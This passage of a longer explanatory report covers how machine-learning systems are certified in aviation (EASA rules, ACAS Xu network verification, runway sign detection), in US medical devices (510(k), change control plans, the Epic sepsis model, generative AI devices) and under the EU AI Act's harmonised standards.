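2. Show that the pictures represent those conditions, record where they came from, and keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures.
3. Train the model, then show that it performs well enough on new pictures and that small changes to a picture do not upset it.
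4. Install the model on the aircraft's own hardware and verify it again, because the conversion can change its answers.
5. Monitor its performance in service.

Engineers draw this process as a W, made of two of the usual V-shaped project diagrams. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the first V as covering design and validation, and the second as covering implementation and verification on the target hardware.

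The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than this. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude nearly every deep network. EASA's stated aim in 2021 was only to open the black box "as much as practicable".

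### What the drafts allow in late 2026

EASA's new rules and the joint standard are both unfinished. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

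In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its last planned concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. It adds guidance on systems that may operate with no human present, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic), and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards).

The joint standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, has been delayed. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

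The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Developers cannot use the standard above level C, where a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA told Halldale that its own proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system can be, and does not permit learning during operation.

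These limits are sensible for a new technology, but they rely on the hazard assessment being right. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which corresponds to level C.

### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

The most closely studied networks in aviation are prototypes for avoiding mid-air collisions. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Its planned successor is ACAS X. The drone version, ACAS Xu, adds instructions to turn left or right. Engineers modelled how two aircraft might move after each possible instruction. An optimisation program then scored every instruction in every situation, aiming to prevent collisions without too many needless alerts, and stored the scores in a table.

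*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal part of the ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 gigabytes even after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180. That is too big for a recent flight-management computer, which has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network trained to reproduce the table takes far less space.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied a prototype made of 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. Each network takes as input the distance to the intruder, two angles, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five instructions: "clear of conflict", a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to the left or right, and a strong turn (3 degrees per second)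 to the left or right. The prototype selects the instruction with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers of 50, with about 13,300 weights and constants.

Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance, angle and speed vary continuously, so a network could still give a wrong answer somewhere between the tested values.

### A proof for two neurons

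Katz and colleagues set out to prove properties for every input in a region. The idea fits in a network of two neurons. Suppose it takes the distance d to an intruder, in kilometres, and computes an urgency score s:

a = max(0, d − 2)

b = max(0, d − 6)

s = 5 − a + b

The aircraft turns if s is at least 3. Engineers want to prove that it never turns when the intruder is between 5 and 10 km away. The solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, searches for a violation, which would be a distance in that range where s is at least 3.

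1. **Bound each neuron.** In this range d − 2 lies between 3 and 8. It is always positive, so the solver can replace a with d − 2. But d − 6 lies between −1 and 4, so b could be zero or positive.
2. **Try the bounds alone.** With a at its lowest (3) and b at its highest (4), s would be 6. This does not settle the question, because a and b can't take those values at the same distance.
3. **Split on b.** If d is at most 6, then b = 0 and s = 7 − d, which is at most 2. If d is more than 6, then b = d − 6 and s = 5 − (d − 2) + (d − 6) = 1.

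Neither case allows a score of 3, so the property holds at all of the infinitely many distances. If the range had started at 3 km, the first case would have given s = 4 at d = 3, and the solver would have returned that distance as a counterexample.

Each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by letting neurons temporarily break the max rule. It splits on a neuron, treating the on and off cases separately, only after several attempts to repair the violation. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

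### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
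| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never chooses "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| With an intruder close on the left, the network chooses "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never chooses a strong turn | No answer in time for 1 network | – |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the network chooses "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

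The proofs are an advance on testing, and the last counterexample shows that the method also finds faults. The second row is harder to interpret because the engineers found violations in 35 networks and then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, on the grounds that the networks tend to repeat the previous instruction. They may have corrected a badly written property or relaxed a good one, and the solver cannot determine which.

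The properties also concern one instruction at a time, but a collision depends on a series of instructions and on how both aircraft move. Christensen and colleagues cite later proofs about whole encounters for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

### Larger networks and rounding errors

A "complete" tool such as Reluplex will eventually prove or refute any property it can express, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster tools rely more on bounds, as in the second step of the toy proof, and sometimes fail to prove a property that is true. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for collision avoidance that found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

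Researchers have extended the methods to the convolutional networks used for images, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) does so for Reluplex itself. In annual competitions, the best tools now handle image networks with millions of weights. However, they mostly prove "local robustness", meaning that no small change to the pixels of one picture will alter the network's answer. Such a proof would rule out AlexNet labelling an altered school bus an ostrich, but only for that one photograph. Faster computers won't make it possible to prove that the network recognises every runway sign, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are runway signs.

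Most of these proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round real numbers. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3. Rounding can affect the proof in two places.

The solver itself may introduce rounding errors. Reluplex performs millions of steps on a large network, and using exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues therefore used floating-point numbers, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps, and restored the equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this increased confidence in the result but did not guarantee that it was correct.

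The aircraft's computer also rounds, perhaps differently, because it may add the products in another order or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If "weak left" and "clear of conflict" have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one is chosen. Engineers can allow for this by proving a stronger property, such as that the wrong instruction's score is always worse than the right one's by more than the largest possible rounding error. They then need a reliable limit on that error for the actual chip and compiler. The proof about seL4's C code had a similar gap until seL4's developers checked the compiled program.

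### Generalisation bounds

When nobody can write down the property, developers have to rely on examples. A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues note that EASA asks for such bounds in its guidance.

The simplest bound starts with one model chosen in advance. If engineers check it on n random examples, the chance that its error rate in the sample is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training instead picks a model that looks good from a set of H possible models, so there are H chances to be misled, and the combined probability is at most H × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

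true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 numbers. If each takes 32 bits, there are about 2⁴²⁵'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and ln H is about 295,000. With δ at 1 per cent, the results are:

| Case | Examples | How much higher the true error may be |
|---|---|---|
| Network of this size, training examples | 50,000 | 172 percentage points |
| Network of this size, training examples | 1 million | 38 percentage points |
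| Network of this size, training examples | 1.5 billion | 1 percentage point |
| One finished model, fresh test examples | 50,000 | 0.7 percentage points |

The first bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The second is valid, but it means only that a model with 1 per cent training error will be wrong no more than 39 per cent of the time, which is of little use to a certifier. These are also very small networks. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for the worst possible model, which training rarely produces. Researchers have derived tighter bounds from properties of the trained model, but even a limit of 1 per cent would be far too high for most aircraft functions.

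The last row shows why separate test data matter. The developers fixed the model before testing it, so H is 1 and the large term disappears. H is 1 only if nobody used the test pictures to choose the model. A team that looks at the test results, retrains and tests again on the same pictures is choosing among several models, so its test results become less reliable with every round.

Every row also relies on the assumptions that the examples are independent and that new data come from the same distribution as the old. Li and colleagues use the second, "no distribution shift", as their main example of an assumption that links a guarantee to the real world, and it is demanding. If the developers collected their runway pictures in summer and 2 per cent of signs in service are partly covered by snow, a model that misses all the snow-covered signs will have an error rate of at least 2 per cent,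 however many summer pictures it classified correctly.

The ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in a region, common or rare, so they do not depend on this assumption, but they do require a written property to prove. Developers of a camera system usually have neither such a property nor firm knowledge of how often each kind of picture will occur.

### Small networks with a fallback

Optimists can point out that aircraft do not need general-purpose AI. Some useful networks are small, take a few numbers with known ranges as input, and can have a conventional fallback. For collision avoidance, the specification is complete, because the network only has to reproduce the table.

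Christensen and colleagues used this to build what they call a safety net. They ran the network on every entry in the table for the simplified systems and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the computer would look up the current situation in this list and run the network only if the situation was not there. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons got at least 97 per cent of entries right. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones, and it agreed with the table at every entry.

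This strong result requires no assumption about how the network works, but it covers only the points in the table, and a real distance or angle usually falls between them. An earlier safety net covered continuous regions by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes and using verification tools on each. To keep the task manageable, the researchers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only intruders already at a conflicting height. The tables for the full ACAS X systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those Christensen and colleagues compressed.

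Sceptics can reply that the method works because engineers already had a table of the right answers and just wanted to store it in less space. No such table could exist for a camera, since even a grey picture of 12 by 12 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10³⁴⁶ versions. A fallback has the same difficulty as the conventional monitors around industrial AI, because something has to recognise that the network is wrong. If the fallback is the pilot, the safety argument depends on how people react, as it did for the 737 MAX.

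The sceptics are right that success with ACAS Xu doesn't carry over to networks that process camera images. Those networks need a different kind of evidence, but that is no reason to keep small, fully checked networks out of aircraft.

### Runway signs and the first certification projects

Researchers have tried out this evidence on networks that recognise airport signs. According to Christensen and colleagues, a demonstration with runway signs showed that machine learning can fit existing development standards up to level C.

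Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyzes a similar system, which warns a taxiing crew that they are approaching a "no entry" sign. The pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, so engineers rate the loss of a warning as "minor" and allow at most one per 1,000 flight hours. After accounting for other causes of failure and an average of two signs per flight, the learned component's probability of missing a sign must be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴.

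The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect signs from up to 85 metres away. At top speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres during a three-second reaction and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. This leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for recognition, and the system bases its decision on 12 pictures.

Suppose the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 pictures. If the network misses one picture in ten and the misses are independent, the system will fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. But misses in successive pictures are not independent, just as they are not for a car's pedestrian detector. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it every time, the failure rate is at least five times the limit. Testers should therefore count signs rather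 than pictures. If the system confirmed every sign in a test of about 23,000 chosen independently, that would show with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is within the limit. A test of that size is feasible.

Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components, which would reverse DO-178C's policy of setting none for software. The committee behind ARP6983 also treats machine learning safety as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable errors.

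EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that existing rules do not cover. EASA issued it after receiving a proposal, during recent certification projects, to build a deep neural network into an aircraft. The condition applies to small aeroplanes and requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in EASA's 2021 guidance, including those on data, robustness and unintended functions. It specifies the evidence an applicant must supply, but is not itself an approval.

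Approval of systems with more authority appears to be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for AI that acts under human oversight or that people can override, and none before 2050 for AI that people cannot override.

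## Medical devices that change after approval

The draft aviation standard covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. Makers of medical AI want to keep improving their models with data from new patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this on certain conditions, and can now approve a device together with a plan for changing it.

### Clearance by comparison

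Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). The maker chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The maker does not have to run a trial on patients. The FDA has stricter routes for high-risk devices and for new kinds of device with no predicate.

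A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. Lunde's *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) points out that this can pass on gaps in evidence, because many of the predicates never had a rigorous clinical test either.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, covers how the maker develops and maintains the software, whereas clearance covers the product. The maker assumes that the software will fail and classifies it by the harm that could follow, so nobody has to estimate a failure rate. Software that could contribute to death or serious injury is in class C, software that could contribute to a lesser injury is in class B, and the rest is in class A. Class C requires the most work, including a detailed design for every unit of code. After release, the maker has to analyse each proposed change for new hazards,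 test it and record it. For class B and C software, the maker must also specify what any outside component has to do and check the supplier's published list of faults. A maker can follow all of this with a trained model, but the standard doesn't set requirements for training data or a minimum level of accuracy.

A maker needs a new 510(k) submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. According to a summary by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, of the draft of the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change that could create a hazardous situation or affect how the device works clinically would probably need a new submission. A pure security update usually would not. Retraining a diagnostic model nearly always affects how it works clinically, so each improved version needed its own submission. This gave makers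 a reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed.

### A plan for changes, approved in advance

In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA (2025) has since reissued it under the same title.

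One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that examines chest X-rays of patients with feeding tubes and moves an image up the radiologist's queue if a tube seems to be in the wrong place. The maker wants to retrain the model so it also works with other X-ray machines. The example uses letters instead of numbers for the pass marks, so the figures here are invented.

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker will retrain the model on images from two more brands of X-ray machine. The original model catches 85 per cent of misplaced tubes, a figure known as its sensitivity. The description also gives the expected frequency of updates, and says whether they will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same version.
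2. **Modification protocol.** For each new brand, the maker will collect 400 images of misplaced tubes from hospitals that supplied no training data. Two radiologists will decide where each tube is, and a third will settle disagreements. The update passes if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for sensitivity is at least 80 per cent on each new brand. Similar limits apply to false alarms and to the old machines. The protocol also covers how the maker will tell users about the update and monitor it.
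3. **Impact assessment.** The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. Retraining for one brand might, for example, make the model worse on another brand or on children.

Suppose the retrained model catches 344 of the 400 misplaced tubes on one new brand, or 86 per cent. The interval is

0.86 ± 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 400) = 0.86 ± 0.034

The lower end is 82.6 per cent, so the model passes. If the maker had collected only 100 images and the model had caught 86, the lower end would be 79.2 per cent and the same model would fail.

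The maker releases the update only if it meets every limit, and keeps a record either way. The FDA allows another test if the cause of a failure turns out to lie outside the plan, but reusing the same test images would make the result less reliable, as with the runway pictures.

The agency also expects makers to compare each update with both the previous version and the original. If a protocol compared each version only with the one before and allowed it to be two percentage points worse, the device could be ten points worse after five updates without failing a test. Comparison with the original prevents this. For the same reason, a competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, without any changes made under the plan.

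Anything outside the plan probably needs a new submission. In one FDA example, the maker uses the same images to train the model to detect collapsed lungs, which it does as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes. This still needs a submission because the plan didn't include it. In another example, a maker needs a submission for a planned change because it has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol.

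A plan is only useful if the maker can define a good future model before building it. To do that, the maker needs an agreed way to establish the right answer for each patient. The maker also has to know which differences between patients, and between machines, affect the model's accuracy. The FDA therefore recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also has to know that accuracy on the test images will carry over to the hospitals that use the device.

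### The Epic sepsis model

Accuracy often does not carry over to new settings. The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. US law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device, and Epic sold the model without FDA clearance, so its record does not show how well clearance works.

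Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

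Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. Part of the gap therefore came from a disagreement about what the model should predict.

The model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

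Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For a fair comparison, they set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

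| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four health systems. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. But each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the study does not show that one fixed model works everywhere. The health systems' thresholds also differ so much that Michigan would catch far fewer cases if it used Emory's.

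The excluded cases were patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for these patients. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 70 per cent of sepsis cases, and 60 per cent of them would have had a usable warning, which is 42 per cent of all sepsis patients.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

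### Recalls and missing clinical studies

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, though the agency warns that the list is incomplete. Few of these devices have had a rigorous clinical test. Of 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025, Lunde could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

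Lee and colleagues found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled by November 2024, some of them several times. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. Much of this gap may reflect other differences between the devices, since products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for software alone. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the paper estimated the chance of a recall within a year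 at 3.7 per cent with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without. Both estimates are so uncertain that there may be no difference.

A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in their study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies' products may also have more users, who find more faults.

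### Three ways performance can change

**The maker updates the model.** US rules handle this best, because they require either an approved plan or a new submission for any significant change. European law has a similar concept called "substantial modification".

**The patients or equipment can change while the model stays the same.** Suppose a sepsis model catches 60 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 12 per cent of other patients. At a hospital where 6.4 per cent of patients develop sepsis, about a quarter of its alerts are right. At a hospital where 1.8 per cent do, about one alert in twelve is right. Because the software hasn't changed, the maker doesn't have to file a new submission. Makers must report serious incidents, but no general US rule requires them to keep measuring accuracy at each hospital. The FDA asks makers with a change plan to describe how they will monitor performance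 or explain why they don't need to. In 2025, the agency also asked the public how to detect and respond to changes in performance, according to Mondaq.

**Users change how they rely on the device.** Suppose images showing a misplaced feeding tube used to wait two hours for a radiologist. With the program, the 85 per cent that it flags wait 20 minutes and the rest wait three hours, for an average of 44 minutes. Then the staff come to trust the program and leave unflagged images until the next morning, 12 hours later. The average wait rises to 125 minutes, slightly longer than the original two hours, even though the model's accuracy has not changed.

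The rules barely address this third kind of change. Ren and colleagues found that the most commonly reported problems among the 43 recalled devices concerned how people used them, affecting 12 devices. In an appendix question, the FDA suggests that makers consider how to track misdiagnoses that are partly due to the device but do not count as reportable incidents. Makers have no duty to answer the question.

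Users' reactions can also distort the measurements. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and then be counted as a correct prediction. The researchers found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

### Devices built on language models

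As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, including language models, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive also found no regulated device of this kind on the market.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency stresses is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and comments closed on 19 October.

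Under the paper's proposal, a device's risk rating would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach. Testing would start with benchmarks and then move to clinical evidence, which could range from a review of old cases to a prospective study. One option in between is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a real clinic but nobody acts on its answers.

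Most makers will probably rent a language model from an AI company instead of training their own. The supplier may replace the model, and the device will then give different answers even though its maker has changed nothing. A change plan doesn't fit this situation well, because it assumes the maker decides when to make a change and tests it before release. IEC 62304's rules on outside components also assume the maker knows which version is in the product. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that makers may have little access to information about a supplier's model.

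According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper covers ways to detect and handle such changes. One idea is a voluntary "master file", in which the supplier would confidentially describe the model's design and training data to the FDA, along with the supplier's commitments on updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and makers would still have to show that their own device is safe and effective.

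The commitments on updates would be the most useful part. If the supplier promises to keep the old version available until the maker has tested the new one, the maker can treat the switch as a planned change. Without that promise, the maker can run a fixed set of questions every day and compare the answers, but patients may receive new answers before the maker detects a change.

### Can monitoring replace knowledge before approval?

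Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval if the maker monitors the device continuously afterwards. The maker could repeat benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for drift. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* was written by an adviser to device makers who had asked the agency for this arrangement. Yesil Science's blog post *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes an FDA pilot that already lets makers provide such devices to patients first and prove their safety later.

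There is a good argument for monitoring these devices in use, because nobody can test more than a tiny share of the conversations a language model might have. A developer's accuracy figures also may not hold at another hospital, as happened with Epic's first model, whereas monitoring measures accuracy where patients are receiving care. The Chamber of Commerce adds that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

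Monitoring works only if someone finds out the right answer, including for patients the device did not flag. This is easy for a device that checks feeding tubes on images, because a radiologist eventually reads every image. It is harder for sepsis, and harder still for a chatbot whose users never report what happened.

There must also be enough cases. Suppose a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the program's sensitivity falls from 85 to 75 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs

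n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 91

misplaced tubes. If it sees four a month, this takes almost two years, and the program will miss about nine more of them than it would have before. Fifty such hospitals could pool their data and reach 91 cases in two weeks, but a fall at only one of them would disappear in the average. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for devices that are used often, whose mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. It is a poor one for rare and deadly mistakes. The maker also needs a way to return to an earlier version, which may not exist if the supplier has withdrawn it.

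According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), healthcare providers want the FDA to hold makers responsible for safety and performance, because makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the sepsis model on their own patients. Monitoring needs information from both, because the maker knows when the model has changed and the hospital knows what happened to the patient.

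## The EU AI Act's harmonised standards and management-system certificates

A program that reads X-rays in a European hospital must satisfy the AI Act as well as medical law. The act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of some regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, exam marking, credit checks and border control.

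The act's duties are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and people must be able to oversee it effectively. Legislators left standards bodies to work out what this means in practice. By late October 2026, the EU had listed one standard for the act, which concerns how companies organise their work.

### How following a standard shifts the burden of proof

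EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements" and standards supply the technical details, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. For the AI Act, the process has four steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular topics. Its request covers ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and quality management.
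2. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the act.
4. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

Authorities must then presume that a system built to the listed standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it breaks the law. Makers can instead demonstrate conformity in another way, but then they don't get the presumption.

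The presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), so a maker who follows a standard on data gets no presumption about accuracy. If standards are missing, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself (European Commission, *Article 41*).

The presumption of conformity determines who has to prove what. It adds no evidence about the system, so it is only as reliable as the standard it is based on.

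### Which systems need an outside assessor

An outside assessor under the act is called a notified body, a firm or laboratory that a government has designated for the job. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments set out who assesses what:

| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker or a notified body if the maker has fully applied the listed standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
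| Other sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control | The maker |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A face-recognition company without standards to follow has to go to a notified body, while a company that sells hiring software assesses itself whether or not a standard exists. The hiring-software company decides what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether its product achieves it. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to uses such as hiring if it finds that self-assessment works badly and that there are enough assessors.

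A maker does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains AI. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they follow listed standards. Under the act, makers keep this option only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of its technical requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards are unfinished, so makers cannot use the option yet.

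Governments also have to designate notified bodies for particular kinds of AI. The official list of categories includes one for "emerging" technologies such as agentic AI. A notified body could hold this designation before there is an agreed method for assessing such systems.

### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed it. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request to fit the final law and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed.

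The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It came into force six days before the first duties were due to start. Its preamble gives the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

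CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. European Parliament Research reported that month that the other standards were still in development. They include the draft prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, for which it relies on a voluntary code of practice.

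A high-risk AI product that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. No similar rule exists for the accuracy or robustness requirements.

Systems already on sale get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives makers a reason to avoid changing an old model, as US rules on medical devices did before the FDA accepted plans for changes.

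### What EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates tell a buyer

Article 17 of the act requires makers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, meaning the responsibilities, procedures and records through which a company controls its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the new standard gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining such a system in any sector.

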